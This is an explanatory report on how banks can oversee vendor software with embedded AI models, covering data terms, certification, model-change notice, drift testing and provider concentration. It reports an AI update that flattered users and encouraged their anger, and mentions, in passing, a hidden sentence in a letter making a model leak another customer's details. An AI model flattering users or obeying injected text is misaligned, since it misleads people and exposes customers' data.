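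| Compensation in proportion to the loss | For trial ("beta") services, liability stops at $1,000 or the past year's fees, whichever is less | The vendor may have built the feature on a trial service |
| The feature stays available | Anthropic may end access to its special-access programs, "with notice, if any" | The vendor cannot promise more notice than it gets |
| One company answers for an outage | Anthropic takes no responsibility for the cloud platforms that resell its models | The vendor may have to chase two companies |

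Under its 2025 terms, OpenAI did not train on text that companies sent through its API unless they opted in, but it kept the text for up to 30 days to look for abuse unless it had approved the customer for zero retention. In its own 2025 terms, Google promised paying users of its Gemini API that it would not use their prompts to improve its products. It made no such promise to free users and warned them that human reviewers might read what they sent. A developer who tested the summary feature with a few real letters on a free Gemini account would have put those letters under the weaker terms.

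All three companies gave customers better protection on training than on retention. A bank that asks only whether the provider trains on its data will usually be told no, and may never learn that the provider stores the letters for a month.

The vendor can't change these terms, so the bank should ask for promises about the vendor's own conduct. For example, the vendor can promise not to send the letters to any model whose provider may keep them, and it can honour this by checking the terms before it switches models. A promise that Provider A will not keep the letters would depend on Provider A. The bank can ask for similar promises about the training switch, trial services and free accounts. These clauses require little of the vendor, so even a small bank has some hope of getting them.

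### How much a bank can demand

In their May 2026 report, the Consumer Bankers Association and its three partners say weak bargaining power is a problem for banks of all sizes, especially small and mid-sized ones. A large vendor may refuse to share information on how it built a product, its test results or its performance data. The groups say this happens most in core banking, payments, cloud services and consumer reporting. They argue that the problem is worse for AI because banks depend on so few cloud companies and model developers that they cannot credibly threaten to leave, and they describe the leverage behind due diligence as "effectively absent".

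The evidence is thin for such a strong claim. The groups held a roundtable where remarks could not be attributed, and they give no count of refusals and no named example. The attendees included JPMorgan Chase, Capital One, PNC and Fiserv, a large core provider. A reader can't tell whether a complaint came from a bank with trillions of dollars in assets or from the association that represents small banks. The general picture is still believable, because providers publish standard terms like Anthropic's partly to avoid negotiating with each customer.

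The report also found that many young financial technology companies and smaller vendors answer due diligence questions badly because they don't know the rules that banks work under. The groups consider this as frustrating for banks as a refusal from a dominant supplier, but it is easier to fix. The complaints vendor may never have heard of the 2023 guidance, and it might send far better answers if the bank enclosed an example of a good answer.

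The fictional bank also has a different bargaining problem from the one in the report. Its vendor is small enough that one bank's business matters to it, so the bank can probably get almost any promise it asks for, including promises that the vendor cannot pass on to Provider A. Once the bank has the terms it wanted, it has little reason to check for promises of this kind.

Banks can improve their position by acting together. The 2023 guidance mentions negotiating as a group, and a dozen banks that use the same complaints product could agree on one set of clauses. The trade groups also want the agencies to accept reports from banks when a vendor refuses necessary information, and to use patterns in those reports to decide which companies to examine. This would cost little and might make large vendors more careful. For embedded models, the report form would need a space for the vendor's reason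 for refusing. The bank has never asked Provider A for anything, so a count of refusals alone would make the small vendor look responsible for the provider's confidentiality terms.

### When the vendor refuses

If the vendor replies that its agreement with Provider A is confidential and that it cannot say how long Provider A keeps the letters, the bank has several options under the 2023 guidance and can combine them.

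The bank starts by recording the gap. An entry of "Retention period: not provided" leaves out the risk. A better note explains that Provider A holds full letters with names and account details for an unknown time, and that after a breach there, the bank might be unable to tell whose letters were involved. The note should also include the date and the vendor's reason for not providing the period.

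The bank can then check the provider's public terms, which are available even if the vendor's agreement is confidential. The vendor can probably also answer narrower questions, such as whether it is on Provider A's standard terms, which model name its software requests, and whether any data-sharing setting is switched on. If the vendor is on standard terms, the published retention period is the answer to the original question. The bank also has its own contract with Provider A for the staff assistant, so it can ask its contact there to explain the default terms for API customers, without asking about the vendor's account.

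If that fails, the bank can add controls, but they have to fit the gap. Requiring employees to open the original letter protects customers against a missing grievance, but it doesn't address the copy of the letter on Provider A's computers. For that, the bank could ask the vendor to remove names and account numbers before sending the text, or it could keep the most sensitive complaints, such as those that mention illness, out of the feature.

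The last option the agencies mention is to choose another vendor or do the work in-house. Leaving the vendor would be as disproportionate here as for the bank in Dublin, and the next vendor may well use Provider A on the same terms. Switching the feature off is less drastic, and the bank should be ready to do so while it waits for answers, since a vendor has more reason to reply quickly when its new feature is off.

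A named person has to accept any remaining risk. The head of complaints should not be the only one to sign, because they benefit from the faster work. Under the guidance, the board should be aware of contracts for higher-risk activities, so a bank that treats complaint handling as critical could describe the gap in a sentence or two in its next board report.

### Shared certification: BISDO and RAMP

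The trade groups propose a standard set of vendor questions, a "common app" that the agencies would recognise as meeting the basic documentation requirements. The FDIC's plan for a certification body is more ambitious. The idea dates back to at least 2020, when the FDIC asked for comments on a voluntary programme that might certify technology suppliers and aspects of models.

*Banking Innovation Standards Development Organization* (2026), a draft term sheet dated July 21, proposes an organisation of that name (BISDO) that would write or adopt standards. A certification programme called Risk-Assessed, Manageable Partnerships (RAMP) would certify vendors or individual products. Independent assessors would examine the vendor and write a report, RAMP would decide on the certificate, and a registry would list the result with its scope, dates and any conditions. Participation would be voluntary,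 and banks could still use unlisted vendors. *Planned FDIC standards for tech vendors may help small banks* (Lucy, 2026) described the August talks with trade groups as early. Clark Hill expects the FDIC to provide seed funding.

For an embedded model, the most valuable part of the draft is its list of assessment methods, which includes software testing, technical validation and a review of subcontractor materials. An assessor could run a thousand invented complaint letters through the product and count the omissions. No document the vendor can offer today contains such a test by an outsider. One test would serve every bank that uses the product, and the vendor could spread the cost across them. Under the draft, specialised testing firms and university laboratories could help. The draft explicitly covers models, so a model provider might also seek a certificate, which could settle questions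 about storage and security for many vendors at once.

Under the draft, federal agencies would also accept a bank's reliance on a certificate for due diligence when it takes on a vendor, and would not act against the bank over that decision. The certificate would not be a safe harbor for how the bank manages the vendor afterwards. The complaints vendor added its letter summaries years after the bank signed, so a certificate for the original product would have protected the bank's decision to buy it but would not have covered the summaries.

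It is unclear whether a certificate would keep up with such changes, because the drafters have not decided which changes would trigger a new assessment, how RAMP would notify banks, or which registry fields would be public. The proposed fields do not include subcontractors. If the registry listed the model provider behind each certified product, a small bank could quickly complete several rows of its inventory and see which of its products share a provider.

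Mittal (2026) argues in *The FDIC's fintech certifications end where partnership risks begin* that certification cannot account for the risks specific to one partnership. Better drafting cannot remove this limit. For example, the same certified complaints summary is a convenience at a bank where employees glance at it and then read the letter, but a hazard at one where they act on it without opening the letter. The 2023 guidance already expects a bank to weigh the conclusions of shared due diligence against its own circumstances.

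The assessors' independence also needs attention, because vendors would probably pay for their own assessments. In one existing industry scheme, the Coalition for Financial Ecosystem Standards (CFES) announced a programme for independent assessors in March 2026, and one of the first four firms to qualify was FS Vector, the advisory firm that houses the coalition. The coalition also co-wrote the May report, which asks regulators to support certification. Its certificates can still have value, but a bank should find out who assessed a vendor and who paid. The BISDO draft calls for conflict-of-interest controls but leaves the details for later.

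The law firm Clark Hill asks whether the new body would have the expertise to certify fast-moving technology, and whether certification would become compulsory in practice. It also notes that the Federal Reserve has given no sign of joining. Meanwhile, *New standard-setting body created to streamline how financial institutions assess third-party technology* (Jaeger, 2026) reports that the industry launched a voluntary Third-Party Assessments and Standards Council in November. The American Fintech Council, which has also worked with the FDIC on BISDO, is a founding member, according to a release carried by Targeted News Service. Banks that want certificates to name the model inside a product, and to expire when the vendor replaces that model, have the best chance of getting both before the standards are written.

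## Changes to the model and notice of them

The bank's information about the complaints product describes it as it was on particular dates. The vendor answered the questionnaire in one month, signed new contract terms in another, and may switch to a different model the month after that. If it did, the summaries would still appear at the top of each case, five lines long and in the same neutral tone, so staff might not notice the change.

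Five kinds of change can alter what those lines contain. They differ mainly in who knows about them and how early.

| Change | Who makes it | Who knows beforehand | How the bank usually finds out |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vendor switches to another model | Vendor | Vendor | Release notes, if the vendor thinks the switch worth mentioning |
| The provider points a model name at a new version | Provider | Provider, and the vendor if somebody there reads the notices | Through the vendor, or not at all |
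| The provider retires a snapshot | Provider | Provider and vendor, usually weeks or months ahead | From the vendor, or when the summaries stop |
| The system that runs the model changes | Provider or cloud host | The company that runs it, though it may not know the change has a fault | From a public account, often weeks later |
| Hidden instructions or filters change | Vendor, or the provider for its own filters | Whoever made the change | Rarely |

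The bank has the best chance of learning about the vendor's own decisions because it has a contract with the vendor. But it cannot work out the vendor's timetable from the provider's. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 4 on June 15, 2026, according to its *Model deprecations*, but Snowflake's *Cortex model deprecations for May 2026* set May 1 as the day that customers of its data software would lose the model. GitHub planned to drop Gemini 2.5 Pro from its Copilot coding assistant on July 31, according to AInauten News' *Upcoming deprecation of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash* (2026), while Google kept serving it to existing users until December.

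### Model names that change their meaning

OpenAI has always been able to point a general name such as gpt-4o to a new version. It moved chat-latest again on October 7, 2026, and recommends its GPT-6 models for production use instead. In January, Google pointed two names ending in "latest" to preview models, which are early releases. Google Cloud says similar names on its platform always lead to the newest *stable* model. A vendor that tells a bank "we use the latest Gemini" could therefore mean a preview model or a stable one.

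Requesting a model by version number used to be safer, but at Google it no longer guarantees much. Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash on August 13, 2026. Fifty-six days later, on October 8, it began sending every request for that model to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google's release notes contain no earlier warning, although the company also lists planned shutdowns on a separate page.

Google gave some notice of its later changes. According to *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* on Releasebot, which collects software companies' announcements, Google gave 29 days' notice on November 2 that requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro would go to Gemini 3.8 Flash, a model from a different product line. Just 45 days earlier, it had told developers that the 2.5 models were not deprecated. On December 1, it gave 14 days' notice of a similar switch from Gemini 4 Argon, which it had released in October, to Gemini 4 Carbon.

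Redirecting requests is convenient for most developers because their software keeps running, but for a bank it is worse than a shutdown. A shutdown would only send employees back to reading the complaint letters. After a redirect, the bank keeps receiving summaries from a model that nobody has tested on complaints. Google warns that Carbon may take longer over complex tasks, so a vendor should check how long its software waits for an answer. That check helps the vendor avoid errors, but it doesn't show whether a summary leaves out a grievance.

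### How much warning providers give

Providers retire old models partly to save money. Anthropic explains that the cost and complexity of serving models grow roughly in proportion to the number of models. It has deprecated most of its models about a year after release. AWS's *Model lifecycle* sets separate terms for models on Amazon Bedrock.

| Service | Stated notice before shutdown | Recent practice |
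|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API | Six months; three for specialised variants and image models; as little as two weeks for previews | GPT-5: six months. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1: three months |
| Anthropic API | 60 days | Claude Opus 4.5: 60 days, ending January 22, 2027 |
| Google Gemini API | Google announces dates model by model | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 29 days. Gemini 4 Argon: 14 days |
| Amazon Bedrock, models launched since September 7, 2026 | 45 days or six months, depending on the model; most get six months | Requests fail after the date, and AWS does not move customers to another model |

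OpenAI's treatment of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 is a reason not to treat these notice periods as guarantees. On October 14, 2026, it announced that both would shut down on January 14, half the notice it promises for generally available models, and it gives no reason in its list of shutdowns. A user on OpenAI's community forum complained in a thread title of a shutdown "without required notice". OpenAI also reserves the right to move faster for safety or compliance reasons, and a government order to withdraw a model would override any notice period.

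Notice policies can change. In a version of *Model Deprecations* from about 2024, Anthropic promised at least six months' notice before retiring a model, and said each new model would stay available until a stated date at least a year after launch. It gave only 60 days' notice for its oldest models because few customers used them. Sixty days is now the rule for every public model, though Anthropic still publishes a date before which it does not expect to retire each one. A bank that recorded six months in 2024 would now have the wrong notice period on file.

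The same model can also have different retirement dates on different platforms. Anthropic's dates do not apply to Bedrock or to the version of its models that Google manages. A developer asking about the *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite retirement date* found October 20, 2026 on Google's cloud platform and no date for its Gemini API. The bank should therefore use the inventory row for where the model runs to find which dates to follow. Where the model runs also affects who gets a warning, because Anthropic emails customers who use its own API but tells those on cloud platforms to look up the date themselves.

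Replacing a retired model is harder for a vendor that fine-tuned an OpenAI model. OpenAI shuts down fine-tuned versions together with the model underneath them. After January 6, 2027, its remaining fine-tuning customers will be unable to create new versions through the self-service platform, so the vendor could not simply repeat its training on the replacement. If it has been telling banks that it runs "our own model", it would soon have to change that description.

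Purchased chat assistants follow another schedule. On January 29, 2026, OpenAI (2026) gave 15 days' notice that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT, with no change to the API. The bank's staff assistant could therefore lose a model that the complaints product still uses.

### Faults in a model that has not changed

A dated snapshot fixes the model's parameters, but not the computers that run the model or the software that picks each fragment of text. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes problems with these in August and September 2025.

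On August 5, Anthropic began sending some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer texts. At first this affected 0.8 per cent of requests. A routine change to how Anthropic spread its traffic made the problem worse on August 29, and in the worst hour, on August 31, 16 per cent of requests went to the wrong servers. On August 25, Anthropic introduced a separate error that occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. That day it also released code that triggered a hidden bug, which sometimes removed the most probable next word from consideration.

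The misrouting was much rarer on the cloud platforms. It peaked at 0.18 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests on Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004 per cent on Google's platform. If the complaints vendor had used Sonnet 4 through Anthropic's own API, a rate of 0.8 per cent would have meant 160 misrouted summaries out of a month's 20,000. Many of those would probably have been fine, but nobody at the bank could have identified which summaries were misrouted.

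Users complained from early August, but Anthropic struggled to tell their reports from the usual complaints about a popular product. Its tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake, and its privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. On September 12, 38 days after the misrouting began, Anthropic told customers in *Model output quality* (2025) that it had found the causes. A contract cannot give a bank advance notice of a fault its provider hasn't noticed, but the bank can ask for prompt notice afterwards, with the dates affected, so that it knows which letters to read again.

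### Changes to instructions and settings

Anthropic had similar trouble in 2026 with Claude Code, a coding assistant that it builds on its own models. Claude Code sends requests to Claude much as the complaints product sends them to Provider A. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a month of user complaints to three changes in Claude Code. The company found no fault in its API.

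- On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning that the model did before answering, because long waits made the program look frozen. Users preferred the better answers, and Anthropic reversed the change on April 7.
- On March 26, it released a feature that cleared the model's old reasoning once after an hour's break. A bug cleared it again at every later step, so the assistant became forgetful and repetitive until Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10.
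- On April 16, it added an instruction to keep final answers within 100 words unless the task needed more. Several weeks of testing had found no harm. A wider set of tests then showed a 3 per cent drop on one measure, and Anthropic removed the instruction on April 20.

The last of these is the closest to the complaints product. A vendor that shortened its summaries from five lines to three would be making the same sort of change, very likely after fewer tests. Anthropic built both the assistant and the model, knew every instruction, and still needed weeks to find the cause.

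On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI gave ChatGPT users a new version of GPT-4o without announcing it beforehand, because it expected the effect to be subtle. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged their anger. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had recognized the problem, and that night it changed the model's hidden instructions. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about a day. In less than a week, a user could have used the old model, the new one, the new one under different instructions and the old one again.

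The update had passed OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. A few expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. None of the tests a model had to pass before release checked for excessive agreement. A bank's exposure would depend on the product. Complaint summaries might become a little more sympathetic to the customer, while a tool that drafts replies might agree to a refund before anyone had checked the account.

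### Detecting a change

The vendor and the bank are suited to different tests for changes to the model. The vendor can check whether the model's answers have changed at all, because it can send the model any text it likes. The bank can check whether the summaries have got worse, because it has the original letters and staff who can identify a grievance.

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats the vendor's problem as a *two-sample test*, a standard way of deciding whether two sets of data come from the same source. The tester repeatedly sends the same prompts to the service and to a reference copy of the model. The tester then adds the average similarity among the service's answers to the average similarity among the reference answers, and subtracts twice the average similarity between the two sets. The result is close to zero if both sets come from the same model.

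Chance alone will produce some gap. To see how much, a tester can pool all the answers, split them at random into two sets, recompute the gap and repeat this many times. A real gap larger than 95 per cent of the shuffled ones suggests that the service differs from the reference. With an average of ten answers per prompt, the method detected a typical alteration 77.4 per cent of the time. The researchers then tested 31 commercial services that offered four of Meta's open-weight Llama models in summer 2024, and 11 gave answers that differed from those of the files Meta had published.

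A difference may be harmless, as when a company compresses a model to save money and loses little quality. The test also needs a reference copy, which nobody outside the provider has for a closed model. The complaints vendor could instead use its own stored answers from last month as the reference. This would show whether Provider A's model had changed since then, but not whether last month's model was the one Provider A advertised.

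Later work made such checks cheap enough to run continuously. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, requested a single fragment of text and recorded the probabilities the model gave to the possible fragments. By averaging these probabilities over repeated requests, they could detect changes as small as one step of extra training, at about a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods. The approach works only if the provider discloses the probabilities.

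Providers are also withdrawing settings that made testing easier. Developers could once turn down a model's randomness so that a changed answer stood out. Anthropic dropped the randomness settings from the version of its API dated October 21, 2026, and Google deprecated them in July. Testers can still compare sets of answers, but they need more answers to do so.

For the bank, the practical question is how many letters its employees have to read. Suppose 2 per cent of summaries omit a grievance and the bank wants to notice if a new model doubles that rate to 4 per cent. It accepts a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm and wants to catch a real doubling four times out of five. The usual formula gives the number of summaries it must check from each model:

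(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.04 × 0.96) ÷ (0.04 − 0.02)² ≈ 1,140

The 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent risk and the 0.84 from the four-in-five target. The bank therefore needs about 1,140 summaries from before the change and 1,140 from after it. At five minutes each, that is 95 hours of reading per model. The fictional bank receives 1,140 letters in two days, so its only difficulty is staff time. A bank with 300 complaints a month would need almost four months to receive that many.

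Smaller tests often miss a rise in errors. The vendor's test in the questionnaire found two omissions in 400 summaries. If the vendor ran the same test on each model, it would detect a rise in the error rate from 2 to 4 per cent less than two times in five. Rarer errors require larger tests. Detecting a doubling from 0.5 to 1 per cent takes nearly 4,700 summaries from each model.

The bank can reasonably reduce the number of letters it reads in two ways. If both models are available at once, it can put the same letters through each. Fewer than 400 letters are enough if the new model makes the same mistakes as the old one plus as many new ones, though the saving shrinks if the two models fail on different letters. The bank can also collect difficult letters, such as those that mention a disputed payment on page three. If the old model fails on 20 per cent of these and the new one on 40 per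 cent, about 80 letters per model will usually reveal the difference. The bank would then know that something had gone wrong, but it would learn little about the error rate on ordinary mail.

A bank that tests every month at the 5 per cent level will get at least one false alarm in nearly half of all years, even if the model never changes. A single bad month is therefore a reason to test again before calling the vendor. Between tests, the bank can watch figures that are easy to collect, such as the average length of the summaries or how often employees change the category they first chose. Anthropic added a check for unexpected characters after its 2025 faults, and the vendor could add one in an afternoon.

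### Whether sixty days is enough

Suppose Provider A gives 60 days' notice that it will retire the model behind the summaries. The vendor needs 25 days to adapt its instructions to a replacement, and the bank needs 45 days to validate the result. If the bank starts only after the vendor finishes, the work takes 70 days and ends 10 days late. In those 10 days, about 6,700 complaints would either get no summary or get one from a model that the bank hadn't finished validating.

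Much of the bank's work does not depend on the new model, though. The bank can choose the test letters, measure the old model's error rate, decide what result would be acceptable and find people to do the reading. If the vendor passes on the notice by day 5, the bank can do 20 days of this work while the vendor builds.

| Day | The vendor tells the bank when the replacement is ready | The vendor passes on the notice by day 5 |
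|---|---|---|
| 0 | Provider A announces the retirement | Provider A announces the retirement |
| 5 | Vendor is working alone | Bank starts preparing |
| 25 | Replacement ready; bank has 45 days of work left | Replacement ready; bank has 25 days of work left |
| 50 | Bank is still validating | Bank finishes, 10 days early |
| 60 | Old model shuts down | Old model shuts down |
| 70 | Bank finishes, 10 days late | |

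Each day the vendor delays after day 5 uses up one of the bank's ten spare days. If the vendor forwards the notice on day 15, the bank finishes exactly as the old model shuts down. A delay that long could easily happen if the notice goes to a developer who is on holiday, or if the vendor uses a cloud platform and nobody there is checking for dates.

The same plan would finish six weeks early with the three months' notice that OpenAI gave for GPT-4o, but 5 days late for Bedrock models with 45 days' notice and 21 days late with the 29 days that Google gave for Gemini 2.5 Pro. With 14 days' notice, as for Gemini 4 Argon, the old model would be withdrawn before the vendor had finished its replacement. Working faster would not solve this, so the bank should decide before notice arrives whether it would go without summaries for a while or accept an untested model.

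### What a notice clause should contain

The Federal Reserve, FDIC and OCC suggest that a bank consider end-of-life problems in the technology its vendor uses. Their examples are programming languages, computer platforms and data storage, which tend to last much longer than a foundation model. DORA's right to object applies to changes of subcontractor, so it may not cover a new model from the same provider. In both places the bank would do better to write its own clause. For the complaints product, it might contain these terms:

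1. The vendor tells the bank before it changes the model, the model's version, the provider or the company that hosts the model, and before it moves from a dated snapshot to a general name.
2. The vendor passes on a provider's notice of retirement or redirection within five days. It gives 45 days' notice of changes that it chooses to make itself.
3. For at least 25 days before the change, the bank can run its own letters through the old and new versions side by side.
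4. The bank can stay on the old version until it approves the new one or the provider shuts the old one down. If the shutdown comes first, the vendor switches the summaries off for that bank unless the bank asks for the new version.
5. If the new version exceeds an agreed error rate and the vendor cannot fix it within 30 days, the bank can drop the feature and stop paying for it. If complaint handling has come to depend on the feature, the bank can end the whole contract without penalty.
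6. The vendor records which model, version and instructions produced each summary, keeps a log of changes to instructions and filters that the bank can read, and reports a provider's fault within two working days of learning of it.

The 45 days cover the bank's 20 days of preparation and 25 days of testing. The records described in the last term would have been the most useful protection in August 2025, because they narrow down which summaries a fault could have affected. Keeping them requires a few extra fields in the vendor's database.

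### The vendors' objection

Vendors would reasonably answer that software like this changes often. Google released four versions of Gemini Flash between May 19 and September 2, 2026. A vendor that adopted each version and gave 45 days' notice each time would announce a new one before some banks had finished testing the last. If 50 banks each approved changes at their own pace, a company with 40 employees could end up running several versions of one small feature. Banks would also spend longer on older models, which may well write worse summaries.

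Security fixes are a stronger reason for an exception. If someone discovers that a sentence hidden in a complaint letter can make the model reveal another customer's details, the vendor should block the attack that day. Advance notice would delay the fix and might show attackers how to exploit the flaw. The clause should let the vendor make an urgent change at once and explain it within two working days. The vendor should also have to say what the fix changed, since a new filter that blocks suspicious letters could also block genuine complaints.

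Vendors may also ask to be excused from notice of "minor" changes. The clause excuses them from advance notice of changes to instructions and filters, as long as they record each change in a log that the bank can read. A vendor may adjust the wording of its instructions every week, so a 45-day wait for each change would be impractical. But the vendor should not decide which changes are small enough to leave out of the log. OpenAI thought its GPT-4o update was subtle, and Anthropic's limit on answer length looked safe after weeks of tests, but both caused problems.

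The argument from constant change is much weaker for the model itself, because the vendor does not have to adopt every new Gemini Flash. A vendor with bank customers can move to a new model twice a year instead of four times in a summer. The right to stay on the old version also costs the vendor less than it seems, because it ends when the provider shuts the model down. If running two versions is still too expensive, a switch that turns the summaries off for one bank gives that bank most of the same protection, and the vendor in the inventory entry already has such a switch.

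A vendor can't promise more notice of model changes than it receives from its model provider, but it can consider notice when choosing a model. It could buy a model with a six-month notice period, or run an open-weight model on its own servers, where the model changes only when the vendor replaces the file. The bank should ask about notice before the vendor picks its next model, because afterwards the vendor can only forward whatever notice its provider sends.

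## Dependence on a few model providers

Each notice clause covers a single product. If Provider A retires a model that 20 of the bank's vendors use, the bank may receive 20 notices in the same week and have to validate 20 products by the same date.

People use *concentration* for several different problems. A bank may rely on one provider for so many products that much of its work stops when the provider fails. Many banks may rely on the same provider and lose service at the same time, which worries regulators even if each bank loses only a product or two. Products from separate companies may also make the same mistakes, so a tool the bank bought to catch errors may miss them. Spreading products across more providers reduces a bank's reliance on any one of them but does much less to prevent shared mistakes, because models from different companies often get the same questions wrong.

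### Counting vendors and counting providers

Suppose the fictional bank finds foundation models in 40 products, each from a different vendor. Economists often measure concentration by adding up the squares of the suppliers' shares. Each vendor's share is 1/40, or 0.025, so the sum is 40 × 0.025² = 0.025. Dividing 1 by that sum gives the *effective number* of suppliers, meaning the number of equally large suppliers that would produce the same sum. Here it is 40, so a report to the board on vendor concentration would look reassuring.

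The bank then asks each vendor which company provides its model.

| Model provider | Products | Share | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider A | 20 | 0.50 | 0.2500 |
| Provider B | 12 | 0.30 | 0.0900 |
| Provider C | 6 | 0.15 | 0.0225 |
| Provider D | 2 | 0.05 | 0.0025 |
| Total | 40 | 1.00 | 0.3650 |

The sum of squares rises from 0.025 to 0.365, and the effective number of suppliers falls from 40 to about 2.7. The bank can repeat the calculation for cloud hosts. If Providers A and B both run their models on the same host, 32 of the 40 products depend on that host, the sum rises to 0.665, and the effective number falls to 1.5.

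The index can mislead because it treats every product alike. Suppose only five of the 40 products handle work with a legal deadline, and four of those five use Provider C. Provider C looks minor in the table, but its failure would hurt the bank most. The effective number for those five products alone is again about 1.5. A bank should therefore calculate the index twice, once for all products and once for those it cannot easily do without.

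Some vendors will refuse to name their provider, but the bank can still calculate a range for the effective number of providers. Suppose it knows the provider for 30 of the 40 products: 15 use Provider A, nine use B, four use C and two use D. If the ten silent vendors all use Provider A, the effective number is 2.2. If they use ten different providers that no other vendor uses, it is 4.8, which is still far below the number of products.

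### What the surveys measure

Regulators usually know less about this dependence than a bank with a good inventory. The Financial Stability Board's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) includes an early 2025 survey of its member authorities, with 28 responses from 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation. The board asked regulators how they monitor AI but did not ask banks which models they use, so the survey leaves concentration mostly unmeasured.

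Most of the authorities collected data on AI adoption. Few assessed how critical the AI services were, and the board saw little evidence that anyone examined in depth how easily a bank could replace them. Fewer than half collected data every year, and none did so more often, although a provider can release several versions of a model in one summer. Definitions were also a difficulty, because some firms report a model they bought and modified as third-party, while others report it as their own.

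One indicator the board suggests fits embedded models closely. Authorities could ask banks what share of the business applications they buy from third parties relies on AI, which the board calls indirect exposure. A bank can answer in minutes if it has given every product a half-hour check, but not if it lists only its contracts with AI companies.

The best public figures come from a survey of British financial firms that the Bank of England and the FCA run every two years. The 2024 survey covered 118 firms (Finextra, *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags*). According to the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), 75 per cent of them used AI, and foundation models accounted for 17 per cent of the uses they reported. The three most common providers made up 73 per cent of the cloud providers that firms named, 44 per cent of the model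 providers and 33 per cent of the data providers, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2024). The share for models was 18 per cent in 2022 (Financial Stability Board).

The regulators published the next survey on October 26, 2026, with a headline adoption figure of 86 per cent (Jakubowski, 2026, *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption*). About 100 firms completed the whole questionnaire, and their answers were self-reported, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, citing the Financial Times (*AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权*, 2026). Most of the comparisons below come from Wraight (2026), *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*, and the latest cloud figure comes from 凤凰网.

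| Measure | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Third-party share of all reported AI systems | 33% | 39% |
| Third-party share of high-materiality systems | 35% | 53% |
| High-materiality systems as a share of all systems | 16% | 7% |
| Three largest suppliers' share of reported cloud relationships (the 2026 figure includes other computing power) | 73% | 79% |

The number of high-materiality systems rose despite the fall from 16 to 7 per cent. If third parties supplied 35 per cent of these systems at the start and 53 per cent at the end, the number they supplied grew by more than half in two years. Only 24 per cent of respondents claimed deep knowledge of third-party systems, against 77 per cent for systems they built, and 81 per cent relied on vendors' assurances and contracts. Forty per cent now rate critical third-party dependence as a high or severe concern, and respondents expect that share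 to reach 63 per cent within three years.

These surveys probably understate the reliance on model providers. A firm can report only the AI it has found, so it may miss a summary feature added in a routine update. A firm that names its software vendor as the model provider makes the market look more varied than it is. The shares are also based on how often firms mention a provider, regardless of the size of the task. Ten firms accounted for 43 per cent of all the systems in 2026, so a small bank that buys nearly everything from vendors has little influence on the totals.

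*The Sovereignty Dividend* (2026), from the technology trade association techUK, concerns competition and choice in AI and cloud computing for financial firms. Wraight reports its argument that British finance can control its technology without owning it, provided it has capability and a choice of suppliers. As an industry position paper, it can't settle how concentrated the market is. It is still persuasive about ownership, because a bank gains little from owning a data centre if it has no model to run there. The argument is weaker for embedded models, because the vendor chooses the model provider. The fictional bank could pick among six complaints products and find that five of them use Provider A.

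The UK government also wants to reduce dependence through more diverse supply and more domestic capability, according to the law firm CMS's summary of the *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* (2026), which the government published on July 14. techUK has separately asked technology providers to be more open about model changes and retirements, information that a vendor could use sooner than a new British model.

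### Why different products make the same mistakes

Suppose the complaints product flags letters that mention a disputed payment. The bank worries about missed letters, so it buys a second tool from another vendor to flag the same kind of letter. Each tool misjudges 5 per cent of letters. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.25 per cent of letters (5 per cent of 5 per cent), or 50 of the month's 20,000. If the second tool errs on half of the letters that the first one gets wrong, both are wrong on 2.5 per cent, or 500 letters. Each tool is 95 per cent accurate in either case, so the bank can tell the two cases apart only by checking both tools against the same letters.

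Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models pick the same wrong answer. They used the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard, and of 349 models to 12,032 questions on another. Because two accurate models agree on many correct answers, the researchers looked only at questions that both models got wrong.

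On the smaller leaderboard, where each question had three wrong answers, two models that both answered wrongly chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with one time in three for random guessing. On the larger leaderboard, the figures were about 42 per cent for the models and 13 per cent for guessing. Models from the same company or with the same underlying design matched more often. The more accurate models also matched more often, even when they came from different companies and had different designs, so buying two of the best models may not produce two independent opinions.

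Models from different suppliers can make the same mistakes. Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X V3, from the company Writer, chose the same wrong answer on 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two. A bank with one product on each model would have recorded two providers in its inventory, but on these questions, comparing the products' answers would almost never have exposed an error that both models made.

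Those models are now old, and multiple-choice questions are very different from complaint letters. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested newer models on a task closer to checking, in which a model reads two answers to a question and picks the better one. On 400 such pairs, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each chose correctly 91 to 93 per cent of the time. The correlation between their errors averaged 0.56, where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means identical ones. They failed together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent.

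The researchers convert such a correlation into a number of independent judges using the formula *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × ρ), where *n* is the number of models and ρ is their average correlation. Three models at 0.56 give 3 ÷ 2.12, or about 1.4. If the bank's two tools had a correlation of 0.56, both would misjudge the same letter about 2.9 per cent of the time, slightly more than the 2.5 per cent in the example. The researchers found no effect from changing companies. Three Gemini models, all from Google, had a correlation of 0.42.

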